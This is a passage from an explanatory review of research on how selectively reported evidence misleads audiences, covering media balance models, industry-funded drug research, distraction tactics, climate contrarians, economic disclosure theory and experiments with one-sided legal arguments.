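A journalist's audience often wants to know how large something is, rather than which of two options to choose. Mohseni and colleagues modelled a reader who learns about a series of events from the news, such as how severe each hurricane season was. The events follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the reader tries to estimate its mean and its variance (how much the events differ from one another). Zero is the "societal neutral point", the value that people regard as normal. The true mean may differ from zero, for example because the climate has changed and public expectations haven't.

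They studied three reporting practices:

- Hyperbole multiplies every event by a fixed factor greater than 1, so a severe season sounds more severe and a mild one milder.
- Extremity bias leaves out every event within a certain distance of zero.
- Fair reporting pairs each event above zero with one below zero, however rare the events on one side are.

Of the reporting practices that Mohseni and colleagues simulated, only hyperbole involves saying anything false. The reader sees 1,000 reports and fits a normal distribution to them by Bayes' rule, without allowing for how the journalist chose them. Mohseni and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each setting. Readers who saw unselected events learned the true distribution, so any errors under the other practices came from the reporting.

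If the true mean and variance are both 1, about 84% of events are above zero, with an average of 1.29, and the other 16% have an average of −0.53. Fair reporting gives the two groups equal weight, so the reported mean is (1.29 − 0.53) / 2, or 0.38. Readers would conclude that typical events were much closer to normal than they are. The table gives the mean and variance of what readers would see under each practice, calculated directly from the bell curve.

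| What the journalist reports | Reported mean | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every event, doubled | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Only events beyond 1 in size | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| Equal numbers above and below zero | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Every event, doubled, with equal numbers above and below zero | 0.76 | 4.94 |
| Only events beyond 1 in size, with equal numbers above and below zero | 0.21 | 2.75 |

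Extremity bias raises the reported mean to 1.66 here and makes events look less varied than they are, because almost all the reported events lie on the same side. If the true mean were zero, events selected by the same rule would have the correct mean but a variance of about 2.5, and readers would think the world was much more volatile than it is.

Fair reporting can partly undo exaggeration. When a journalist doubles every event, fair reporting brings the reported mean down from 2.00 to 0.76, which is much closer to the truth. Mohseni and colleagues found that, across all their settings, fair reporting was associated with smaller errors in readers' estimates of the mean, because it often offset exaggeration and the favouring of extremes. But in the last row of the table, it replaces an error of 0.66 with an error of 0.79 in the other direction. When journalists neither exaggerate nor favour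 extremes, fair reporting never improves the estimated mean.

All three practices distort the mean only when the neutral point is wrong. Mohseni and colleagues describe this as a vicious cycle, in which the public's false beliefs determine what counts as extreme or balanced, and the resulting news creates more false beliefs. But their model keeps the neutral point fixed, and they leave the effect of a moving one for later work.

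Suppose people consider normal whatever they learned from the last batch of news. If the true mean is 1 and reporting is balanced, their estimate goes from 0.38 to 0.61 and then 0.75, getting closer to the truth each time. If journalists report only events more than 1 away from what people consider normal, the estimate goes to 1.66, back to 0.34, and then keeps swinging. Under this simple assumption, balanced reporting mainly slows the public's learning, while reporting only surprising events can keep the public wrong indefinitely.

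### What confirmation bias adds

Mohseni and colleagues then gave readers confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. The further a report is from a reader's current estimate, the more likely the reader is to ignore it. At the strongest setting, readers accept about 32% of reports that differ from their estimate by 1, and about 5% of those that differ by 2.

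This makes extreme and balanced reporting much more harmful. Both practices tend to produce a distribution of news with two peaks, and biased readers drift towards whichever peak is closer. Readers who start out on different sides can become polarised even though they see the same accurate reports. Even two readers who start with identical beliefs can end up at opposite extremes, depending on which reports happen to reach them first.

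Fair reporting is now associated with larger errors in the mean instead of smaller ones, because it steadily supplies readers on the wrong side with true reports that agree with them. The worst combination is a journalist who looks for extreme events and then balances them, writing for readers with confirmation bias. Hyperbole still causes errors but doesn't polarise readers in this way. It doesn't change sceptics' minds either, because it spreads the reported events so widely that almost everyone can find some that fit their views.

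Mohseni and colleagues expect a fairness rule to help a great deal in one case, which they did not simulate. If a very partisan outlet reported only events on one side of the neutral point, requiring it to cover the other side would probably improve its audience's beliefs. Requiring balance would be harmful, however, if the outlet would otherwise report a representative sample.

These are hypotheses for experiments to test. The strength of the reported correlations depends on which settings Mohseni and colleagues chose to run, and the readers in their model never notice that a two-peaked set of reports is an unlikely sample from a bell curve. Real readers might notice, or might become confused. Mohseni and colleagues still make a sensible suggestion, that journalists who report a single striking event should also describe the wider distribution. They apply the same reasoning to social media,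 where they think the debate should focus less on removing false content and more on which accurate content people see.

### Funding the scientists with convenient methods

Companies can also influence which studies get done. A well-known case involves the drugs that doctors used in the 1970s and 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. Large trials that counted deaths showed that these drugs increased mortality, but their results did not come out until the late 1980s. Until then, it had seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives, because irregular heartbeats often came before fatal heart attacks. According to the James Lind Library, a history of how doctors have tested treatments, small trials that measured only heartbeats made this mistake hard to see.

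*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how the weaker of two competing methods for testing the drugs came to dominate. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether those patients survived, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and started testing more rigorously, they cancelled his contracts.

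Funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels. Measuring heartbeats gradually became the default, even for researchers without industry money. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that this could have happened without the companies corrupting anyone. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the 1989 trial that exposed the danger. The companies had picked people who already held convenient views, a process Holman and Bruner call industrial selection.

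Their model starts from Zollman's network of scientists and changes three things. Researchers use different methods, so the same treatment appears to succeed at a slightly different rate for each of them. Some researchers run more trials than others. Researchers also occasionally leave the field, and newcomers adopt the methods of an existing member, most often a productive one. In the simulations, twenty researchers compare no treatment, which truly succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that truly succeeds 45% of the time. A company gives extra trials to anyone whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

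The extra trials give the funded researcher more influence over colleagues and make the next newcomer more likely to learn that researcher's methods. A researcher who gets funding for 100 trials per round on top of the usual 75 is 2.3 times as likely to train the newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs 75. In the simulations, even modest funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. When all researchers used the same methods, the funding had no such effect because the company had no differences to select among.

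Public funding can make this worse. In the model, when a public agency rewarded the most productive researchers and counted their industry-funded trials, it gave more money to people the company had already favoured. When the agency ignored those trials, its grants significantly improved the field's chances of finding the truth.

In the models of selective sharing and biased production, a policymaker who could hear from enough independent scientists would eventually learn the truth. Industrial selection removes this protection by changing what the scientists publish. Pooling the studies doesn't cancel out their errors, because the errors come from a shared method rather than from chance. Someone who pooled every trial of heartbeat suppression would have had strong evidence that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but none about whether they saved lives. Only a different kind of study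 could test that, as the 1989 trial eventually did.

Holman and Bruner's simulations show that honest researchers can become biased as a group, so industry money can do harm even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. The simulations can't show how much of the drug disaster happened this way. Holman and Bruner acknowledge that the researchers had conflicts of interest but argue that these were not the main cause. Measuring heartbeats was also cheaper and quicker, so it would probably have been popular without the companies' help.

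Weatherall and colleagues point out that industrial selection and selective sharing can reinforce each other. A company that funds methods that tend to produce favourable results increases the number of favourable studies by independent scientists, which it can then share with the public.

### Pointing to another true cause

Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on the health benefits of exercise, partly through the Global Energy Balance Network, a group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. A 2017 report by the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the company's influence on research into sugar, obesity and exercise, but did not accuse it of fraud or say that the studies were bad. Exercise does affect health, but the worry was that good research about it would draw attention away from sugary drinks.

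O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, name this practice and analyse it with a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Their example has two possible causes of rising obesity, sugary drinks and inactivity. The chance that obesity rises is 90% if people consume many sugary drinks and are inactive, 80% if only one of these is true, and 10% if neither is.

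In one version of the example, the reader thinks it 80% likely that people consume many sugary drinks and 80% likely that they are inactive. Together these beliefs imply an 83.6% chance that obesity is rising:

(0.64 × 0.9) + (0.16 × 0.8) + (0.16 × 0.8) + (0.04 × 0.1) = 0.836

The reader then learns that inactivity is a stronger cause than they thought, and raises the probability of an increase in obesity to 90% with inactivity alone and 95% with both causes. O'Connor and Freeborn assume that the reader's other beliefs stay the same, including the overall probability of 83.6%. Only the probability with sugary drinks alone can change, and it has to fall from 80% to 50% to keep the overall probability the same.

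But the size of this drop depends heavily on what the reader holds fixed. The reader could be just as consistent by keeping the 80% for sugary drinks and raising the overall chance of rising obesity from 83.6% to 88.4%. Someone who already had strong direct evidence about sugary drinks, such as a good trial, would have little reason to lower the 80%. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem would have no single answer without so many assumptions.

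The second version needs fewer special assumptions. The reader considers whether each cause is actually making people obese, and starts with a credence of 60% that sugary drinks are and 40% that inactivity is. Learning that obesity has risen raises these credences to 77% and 52%. The reader then becomes certain that inactivity is contributing. Since inactivity can now explain much of the rise, the credence for sugary drinks falls back to 63%. Philosophers call this "explaining away". Similarly, if you are sneezing, you become less sure you have a cold when you learn that the pollen count is high.

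A drop from 77% to 63% is modest, and it is the correct response to true information. The reader has learned something about exercise and is still slightly more suspicious of sugary drinks than at the start. O'Connor and Freeborn reply to such objections that the company shares much more about the distracting cause than about its own product, and picks causes that the public has not yet thought about. This is persuasive, though it means much of the harm comes from what the company leaves out, since a reader who had heard as much about sugar as about exercise would have an accurate picture of both.

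The tobacco industry did something similar when it promoted research into other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. Food producers have used this tactic against each other. The sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council funded research on sugar and heart disease.

Companies can also point to the side effects of a policy they oppose. O'Connor and Freeborn give the example of wind power, with a value of +1 for reducing global warming and −1 for harming birds. If the benefit is 80% likely and the harm 50% likely, wind power has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If new evidence raises the chance of harm to 90%, the expected value falls to −0.1 and the policy no longer looks worthwhile. Even if every number is right, the decision could still be wrong, because the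 calculation leaves out the harm that fossil fuels do to birds, which O'Connor and Freeborn describe as much more serious.

In a third variety, a company promotes something that supposedly makes its product safe, such as cigarette filters. This variety usually does involve false claims.

Distraction is difficult to detect by checking studies. A curator could send an official the complete literature on exercise and obesity, null results included and every study properly weighted, and still leave the official too little concerned about sugary drinks. To notice the problem, someone would have to ask which causes the curator left out. That question can't arise in the twenty-study library, because all twenty studies are about the same treatment.

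### When selected evidence reaches scientists

In most of these models, the people who want to mislead the public don't influence what scientists believe. In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that public attacks on climate science had influenced climate scientists too. One of their examples was the supposed "pause" in global warming after 1998, which led to more than 200 papers although the statistical evidence for it was weak or non-existent. Some climate scientists disagreed. In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky published supportive comments from colleagues and replied to a long critique by Richard Betts of the UK Met Office.

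In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a simulation based on real temperature records from 1950 to 2017. It has 1,000 agents, most of them scientists and the rest contrarians. All of them start with a credence of 1% that the climate is warming. Each year, every agent calculates the temperature trend over recent years and updates its belief. The agents then exchange trends five times before the next year's data arrive.

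Scientists look back fifteen years. Contrarians look back only three, and they also subtract 0.015 degrees per year from any trend before they interpret it. The likelihood ratio for an agent who sees a trend of β degrees per year is

10^(β − S)

where S is 0 for scientists and 0.015 for contrarians. A warming trend of 0.015 degrees per year therefore multiplies a scientist's odds by about 1.035 and leaves a contrarian's odds unchanged.

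When Lewandowsky and colleagues removed the subtraction, agents who looked at only three years of data still became convinced that the climate was warming, because short-term trends vary widely but point upwards on average. Choosing short periods could not keep these agents sceptical for decades unless they also misinterpreted the evidence.

Contrarians pass on their three-year trends to scientists before subtracting anything. The scientists therefore receive genuine data over a badly chosen period, which makes this part of the model very close to selective sharing. They trust these trends and update on them as they would on any others. Contrarians discount everything the scientists send them, so influence runs mostly from contrarians to scientists.

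Lewandowsky and colleagues tried contrarian shares of 3%, 10% and 20%, and also varied how often contrarians got to speak. The scientists always reached the right conclusion eventually, but they took longer in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the one in which contrarians made up 3% of the population and sent only 3% of the messages. For the period of the supposed pause, clear delays appeared only when contrarians sent at least 20% of the messages, so the simulations give limited support to the example that inspired them.

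The public did worse in a further simulation, in which 1,000 people learned about the climate only from what scientists and contrarians told them. They came to accept that the climate was warming when contrarians spoke in proportion to their numbers, even at 20%, but remained unsure when half of the messages came from contrarians. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, equal time merely slowed down the policymakers who relied on the journalist. That journalist passed on genuine results, however, whereas these contrarians misinterpreted the data before they spoke.

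The exact speed of learning in this model means very little. Lewandowsky and colleagues chose the formula for the likelihood ratio instead of deriving it from the probability of the temperatures under each hypothesis. Agents also count the same data many times, since this year's fifteen-year trend shares fourteen years with last year's. They treat each colleague's trend as new evidence, although all the trends describe the same planet's temperatures. The simulated public took much longer to accept climate change than the real American public did. Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute this partly to factors the model omits, such as political attitudes and trust in sources.

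The direction of the effect is easier to defend. If scientists take noisy short-term trends from contrarians as seriously as longer ones from colleagues, some of their evidence will be less informative, so they will usually take longer to agree. In the propagandist model, when the problem is hard, a longer debate among scientists gives the propagandist more chances to mislead the public. A small group that slowed the scientists down would then gain this second advantage, even if it never changed their final conclusion.

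## Models in which the audience knows the evidence was selected

The policymakers in the propagandist model do not consider why one source sends them only bad news about option B. This is the main objection to the network results, because Weatherall and colleagues present them as results about people who update rationally on all the evidence they have, and that evidence includes the fact that this source picked the studies.

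David Manheim made a version of this point in a comment published in 2018. Weatherall and colleagues credit him in their paper's conclusion with emphasising that policymakers could change how they update their beliefs to allow for evidence that is "exaggerated, filtered, or otherwise intended to mislead". They agree that this might be possible in some circumstances, but caution that some reasonable-looking rules for handling unreliable sources lead to bad outcomes, including permanent disagreement.

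A policymaker who believes that the source is neutral isn't reasoning badly, because the studies would deserve all the weight they get if that belief were true. So the network results apply to audiences who are wrong about their source, and the objection matters to the extent that real audiences know that it isn't neutral. Since about 1980, economists have studied how much an audience needs to know, using models in which the audience understands who is choosing the evidence and what that person wants.

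### Counting the studies that nobody sent

Suppose the official in the twenty-study library knows that twenty studies exist and that the curator sent every study with fewer than five successes. The five studies on the desk still have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.06. But the official can now work out something about the other fifteen, which is that each had at least five successes. A ten-patient study has a 73.8% chance of this if the true rate is 55%, and a 49.6% chance if it is 45%. Each missing study therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.738/0.496, or about 1.49, and the total is

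0.06 × 1.49^15 ≈ 0.06 × 396 ≈ 24

The sophisticated official's odds of 24 to 1 correspond to a credence of 96%. The naive official's credence fell from 50% to 6% after seeing the same five studies. Reading all twenty studies in the library would have raised the sophisticated official's credence to 98%, so that official loses very little by not seeing the other fifteen.

Most of what the official learns comes from the number of discouraging studies. If the treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about five studies in twenty should have fewer than five successes. If it succeeds 45% of the time, about ten should. A curator who searched the whole library for discouraging studies and found only five therefore unintentionally reveals that the library contains few of them. Going by the number alone, the official should lean towards the treatment if the curator sends seven studies or fewer, and against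 it if the curator sends eight or more.

The same reasoning would largely defeat the propagandist in the network model. Suppose every scientist tests B, which has a success rate of 55%, in studies of ten patients. A policymaker who knew the number of studies and the propagandist's rule would learn about two-thirds as much from the propagandist's bundle as from reading every study in the field. In the actual model, though, only the scientists who favour B test it, so the number of studies changes from round to round. A policymaker who couldn't see which scientists were testing B would not know how many studies there were.

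### How silence unravels

An official who reasons like this also changes what the curator should do. The general argument comes from two 1981 papers, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Sanford Grossman's paper on warranties. For example, a seller might have a product whose quality is anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but can't lie.

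1. Suppose that all sellers stay silent. Buyers assume an average quality of 50 and pay accordingly.
2. Sellers with a quality above 50 are losing money by staying silent, so they prove their quality.
3. Buyers realise that any seller who is still silent has a quality below 50, and assume 25.
4. Sellers between 25 and 50 now gain by proving their quality, so buyers lower their estimate for silent sellers to 12.5, and so on.

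The process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when every seller except the worst has disclosed. Buyers then correctly treat silence as the worst possible news.

It works in the twenty-study library too, as long as the curator can send any number of studies. The official treats each missing study as having a likelihood ratio of 1.49. The curator wants to discourage the official, so sending the five studies with five successes, which each have a ratio of 1, is better than leaving them out. Once the official expects this, the official infers that any missing study has at least six successes and treats it as having a ratio of 1.93. The curator then wants to send the studies with six successes, because their ratio is only 1.49. The same reasoning applies to studies with seven successes and then eight, so the curator ends up sending the whole library.

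But unravelling depends on several conditions. The curator must be able to prove what each study found, at no cost. The official must know that the curator has the studies and which conclusion the curator wants, and must follow every step of the reasoning. A limit on length is enough to prevent unravelling. If the briefing note has room for only five of the twenty studies, fifteen will be missing whatever the curator does, so the official can't infer anything from the absence of a particular one.

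### Two curators with opposite aims

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can protect even an audience that can't reason this way. Suppose that several parties have all the facts, and that whenever the audience is about to make the wrong decision, at least one party would prefer the right decision. That party has a reason to supply the missing facts, so the audience ends up making the decision it would have made with full information.

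In the library, this would mean adding a second curator who wants the official to pay for the treatment. If both curators can send as many studies as they like, the first sends the five with fewer than five successes and the second sends the ten with more than five. Neither sends the five studies with exactly five successes, but leaving them out makes no difference because each has a likelihood ratio of 1. A completely naive official who reads both bundles therefore reaches a credence of 98%, the same as if they had read all 20 studies.

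If each curator can send only five studies, the official sees 55 successes among 100 patients and ends at 88%. This is less accurate, but still far better than the 6% from the discouraging curator alone, and better than the 56% from the balanced selection of five studies. Rival curators each send their strongest evidence, and the best studies in this library are further above five successes than the worst are below it. A journalist who picks typical studies from each side hides most of that difference.

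The protection disappears when the parties share an interest in leaving something out. Two cigarette makers may compete for customers, but neither wants to talk about lung cancer. The opposing party also needs access to the evidence and a way to reach the audience, which a researcher with an inconvenient result may not have.

### When nobody knows how much the curator holds

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out a more basic gap in the unravelling argument, which is that sellers are sometimes silent because they have nothing to report. If buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are hiding bad news, they can't assume the worst about everyone who is silent, so sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for sellers with nothing to report.

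Suppose that each seller knows the quality of the product with probability p, and otherwise knows nothing and has to stay silent. Sellers who know that their quality is above some cut-off will prove it, and those below the cut-off will stay silent. At the cut-off, a seller gains nothing either way, because buyers' estimate of a silent seller's quality equals the seller's true quality. For qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, this gives

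cut-off = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If half of all sellers know their quality, those who know it is below about 41 stay silent. The cutoff falls to 24 if 90% know their quality, but even if 99% do, those below 9 still stay silent. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended Dye's analysis in 1988 and showed that sellers withhold less as buyers become more confident that the sellers have information.

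Buyers in this model lose information, but they are right on average, because their estimate for silent sellers is exactly the average quality of silent sellers. Sellers with bad products gain, and sellers who honestly have nothing to report lose, because buyers suspect them of hiding something. Naive policymakers in the propagandist model can both lose information and be wrong on average, because they don't allow for selection and every study from the propagandist favours the worse option.

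The official in the library faces a similar problem. The table shows what an official who starts at 50% should believe after seeing the same five studies, with 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 successes, under different assumptions about where the studies came from.

| What the official assumes | Credence that the treatment has the higher rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody selected the five studies | 6% |
| Ten studies exist, and the curator sent all those with fewer than five successes | 31% |
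| Twelve exist, same rule | 50% |
| Twenty exist, same rule | 96% |
| Either ten or twenty exist, with equal probability, same rule | 62% |
| Twenty exist, and the curator sent the five lowest | 84% |
| Twenty exist, and the curator picked five at random from those with fewer than five successes | 50% |

An official who doesn't know the total can't judge whether the treatment works without also judging how many studies there are. Five discouraging studies out of ten is about what a success rate of 45% would produce, and five out of twenty is about what a rate of 55% would produce. An official who can't rule out a total of ten can't get close to 96%.

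The curator's rule matters as much as the total. In the last row, the curator stops after finding five discouraging studies, so the official can't tell whether there were five of them or fifteen. The curator would almost certainly have found five if the true rate were 45%, but would have had only a 63% chance if it were 55%. That difference counts slightly against the treatment. But the five results are also a little less bad than discouraging results usually are when the true rate is 45%, which counts slightly in its favour. The two effects almost cancel, so the five studies, though real, give the official almost no reason to change his or her mind.

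A reader who always assumes the worst about curators will also be badly wrong when a curator is honest. Suppose only five studies exist and an honest curator has sent them all. The correct credence is then 6%, but an official who assumes the curator hid fifteen successes will end up at 96%.

But even a little suspicion helps the official a lot in this example. Suppose the official knows there are twenty studies, is 95% sure that the curator picked five at random, and gives a 5% chance that the curator picked the five lowest. A random pick would rarely produce five results this uniformly poor, so the results make deliberate selection more plausible. The official ends up at about 53% instead of 6%. A curator who anticipated this would send a less uniform set.

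### Choosing the test instead of the results

Economists also study persuasion in which nobody hides anything. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*, describe how Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) framed the design of information as "Bayesian persuasion" between a sender and a single receiver. The sender chooses which test to run before knowing the result, and the receiver sees both the test and the result.

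Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts out 30% sure that a defendant is guilty and will convict at 50% or above. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses what investigation to carry out. Out of 100 defendants, the best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, so is exactly 50% sure that each of those 60 is guilty, and convicts them all. A perfectly accurate investigation would have led to 30 convictions.

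The judge's credence is correct every time, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation to put as many defendants as possible just over the threshold for conviction. Even a fully sophisticated judge is not protected against this. A selective sharer, by contrast, chooses among results after seeing them. Bayesian persuasion is closer to a company choosing which trial to fund when it must publish the results, whatever they are.

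### When selected results are better than random ones

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that an official who can read only five studies isn't always better off with five random ones than with five that a biased curator chose. In their model, a researcher sees k results and shows an evaluator the n highest. The evaluator knows both numbers and that the researcher wants a favourable decision. The paper compares the quality of this evaluator's decisions with that of an evaluator who sees n random results.

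For an evaluator who knows how a result was selected, the highest of twenty can be more or less informative than a random one, depending on the shape of the noise. Suppose each result equals the true effect plus an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of twenty results is about 1.87 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only about 0.53. An evaluator who knows there were twenty can subtract 1.87 and get an estimate about as precise as the average of three or four random results. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the highest result has a standard deviation of about 1.26, compared with 1 for a random result, so the evaluator would be better off with a random one.

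Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for when selection helps an evaluator who sees one result. If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, showing the highest of a larger number of results helps the evaluator when the logarithm of −log F curves downwards, and harms the evaluator when it curves upwards. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these cases, because picking the highest of k results only shifts the distribution of the result by log k.

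They also prove that selecting the highest result and selecting the lowest can't both be harmful. Suppose someone draws two results and tosses a coin to decide whether to show you the higher or the lower. If you don't know how the coin landed, you have in effect seen one random result. Learning how it landed can't make you worse off, so at least one kind of selected result must be as useful as a random one. With bell-curve noise, both are more useful than a random one.

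The result is similar in the library example, since the results of ten-patient studies roughly follow a bell curve. An official who knows that the curator sent the five lowest of twenty results ends at 84%, whereas an official who sees five random studies would typically end between 69% and 77%. The first official also knows that none of the other fifteen results is lower than the highest of the five.

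A curator who shows only the results on one side of a fixed threshold, without revealing how many results there were, provides no such floor. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation and prove that it always harms the evaluator when the noise follows a bell curve. Truncation resembles the case in the last row of the table, where the official learned nothing from the five studies.

Di Tillio and colleagues even find cases in which an evaluator should limit how many results they read. If reading results takes a lot of effort and collecting them takes little, an evaluator who insists on seeing just one gives the researcher a reason to collect many and show the best. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of a large enough number reveals almost the whole truth. An evaluator who agreed to read any number of results would get full disclosure through unravelling, but would have to read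 them all, and the researcher might collect fewer.

All of these benefits depend on knowing how many results the researcher had. If the evaluator in the bell-curve example doesn't know whether there were ten or twenty results, the right correction could be 1.54 or 1.87, a gap more than half as large as the remaining noise. Di Tillio and colleagues say that substantial uncertainty about this number tends to harm the evaluator, and that its full effects remain an open problem.

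*Strategic Sample Selection* also considers an unwary evaluator, who doesn't expect any selection. In the paper's example, the researcher shows the higher of two results to an evaluator who has to accept or reject a treatment. Selection leads to more wrong acceptances and fewer wrong rejections. If the evaluator started out undecided, these effects cancel exactly. If the evaluator was leaning towards rejection, selection can improve the decision. The 2018 version of the paper describes a strong lean towards rejection as a realistic case. But as the researcher gets more results to choose from, the unwary evaluator comes to accept almost everything and does no better than someone with no evidence.

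Naive policymakers do so badly against the propagandist partly because they start out sceptical of option B and the propagandist pushes them further in that direction. In the example with two results, an evaluator who already leaned slightly towards acceptance would likewise lose from selection in favour of acceptance.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, compares three ways a researcher could manipulate a clinical trial, in a simple model where each outcome has only two possible values. If wrongly accepting a treatment would do enough harm, the evaluator gains when the researcher uses private knowledge to decide which patients get the treatment, but loses when the researcher runs several experiments and chooses which to report. The evaluator loses even though they fully expect the manipulation. Selective reporting is the closest of the three to selective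 sharing, so the result that selection can help isn't a general rule.

*Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants playing researchers behaved as predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from the predictions.

### Rough ways to discount a source

Few readers will know the total number of studies and the curator's exact rule, but they might still protect themselves with a simpler rule, such as ignoring results that seem very unlikely. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models this with a biased scientist who keeps sending the other scientists results that favour the worse option. As Weatherall and colleagues describe the model, the other scientists do better when they have many links to one another. When they can also ignore data that would be very unlikely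 given their current credences, they do better with larger studies, because the biased results then stand out.

Bias is easier to detect in larger studies. Suppose that the true success rate is 55% and the biased scientist's methods produce successes only 40% of the time. Four successes in a ten-patient study would be unsurprising, but 400 in a thousand-patient study would be more than nine standard deviations below what the other scientists expect.

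This filter works much less well against selective sharing. Holman and Bruner's biased scientist has a different success rate from everyone else, but a selective sharer passes on genuine results from the same source as everyone else's. At a true rate of 55%, about one study in ten has three successes or fewer, so none of the curator's five studies looks impossible, and the official has to test the whole batch to catch the curator. Even at a true rate of 45%, ten unselected studies would all have fewer than five successes only about once in a thousand times. A propagandist who sent five such studies in each of two rounds would therefore look very suspicious to anyone keeping count.

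Discarding evidence because it is surprising also protects mistaken beliefs. A scientist who is confident in the wrong theory will find the best evidence against it improbable and may throw that evidence out.

People can also discount evidence according to who provides it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, describe simulations in which scientists trust one another's data less the more their beliefs differ. All the scientists collect and share real data, and none tries to mislead the others, but the community can still split permanently into two groups. One settles on the better option, while the other stays with the worse one because its members don't trust the data that would change their minds. Many more scientists end up with false beliefs than would without the distrust.

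O'Connor and Weatherall connect this to a long dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Doctors disagree about whether a short course of antibiotics always cures it or whether it can persist and need long-term treatment. Both sides seem to want to learn the truth and help their patients. But those who favour long-term treatment accuse their opponents of serving insurers who don't want to pay for it, and are accused in turn of making money from vulnerable people. More contact between the two sides wouldn't necessarily help, because when distrust causes a split, new links make no difference unless people have some reason to trust their new neighbours. Extra links can reunite the groups in a related model, where scientists split because they want to conform with those around them.

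O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that this kind of distrust is somewhat reasonable, since some sources really are unreliable. But it would probably be a poor defence against a propagandist. The policymakers in the network model start out doubting the better option. If they trusted sources less the more they disagreed with them, they would increasingly discount the scientists and go on believing a propagandist who seemed to share their doubts. They would be correcting for disagreement and not for how the propagandist chose the studies, which is what makes those studies misleading.

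## Experiments with people who see selected evidence

A naive reader who sees only the five discouraging studies from the twenty-study library ends up nearly sure of the wrong answer, while a sophisticated reader who knows the total and the curator's rule can still reach the right one. Psychologists and economists have tested which reader real people resemble. Many people behave like the naive reader even when the experimenter has just told them how the selection works. Others correct for the selection almost perfectly, and a simple reminder can move some of the naive readers towards doing the same.

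### Hearing one side of a legal case

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short accounts of six legal cases based on real ones. In one, a union representative visits a drugstore to talk to employees on the shop floor, as he has done for years. The manager tells him to see them in a back room during their breaks, which the union contract allows the store to demand. He refuses, the manager has him arrested for trespassing, and he sues for false arrest. His side argues that the store suddenly changed its practice to intimidate him. The store argues that it was using a right the contract gave it.

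About 140 students at San Jose State University took part in the first experiment. Thirty-four read both sides of every case and voted on who should win. The others read a neutral background paragraph, usually followed by only one side's arguments. Everyone then predicted how many of twenty people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff.

Brenner and colleagues made it as easy as they could for people who read only one side to allow for the other. They repeatedly told these readers that the voters had seen both sides and that the readings were assigned at random. Every fact in either side's arguments was also in the background paragraph, so a reader could guess most of what the other side would say.

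Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5 and those who read both sides predicted 11.3. The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number were 10.4 votes wide on average, compared with 11.1 for students who read both sides. They should have been less confident, because they had read only half of the arguments.

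The effect on accuracy was mixed. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side missed the true vote by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 points both for those who had read only the defendant's side and for those who had read both sides. The two-sided readers overestimated the plaintiff's support, and reading only the defendant's arguments happened to lower that estimate. Because one-sided evidence can bring people closer to the truth by luck, accuracy on a few cases is a poor test of whether someone has corrected for the one-sidedness.

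Richer presentations didn't help. In another experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors playing the lawyers in the two civil cases. Each side's argument lasted nearly four minutes. The average prediction was 12.6 votes out of twenty after hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer and 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's.

The bias was largest when the voters were evenly split and both sides had persuasive arguments. Selective sharing in the network model also works best on hard problems, but that is because hard problems produce more misleading studies. In the legal cases, the one-sided readers always missed the same amount of material, and the omission mattered more when the missing arguments were good.

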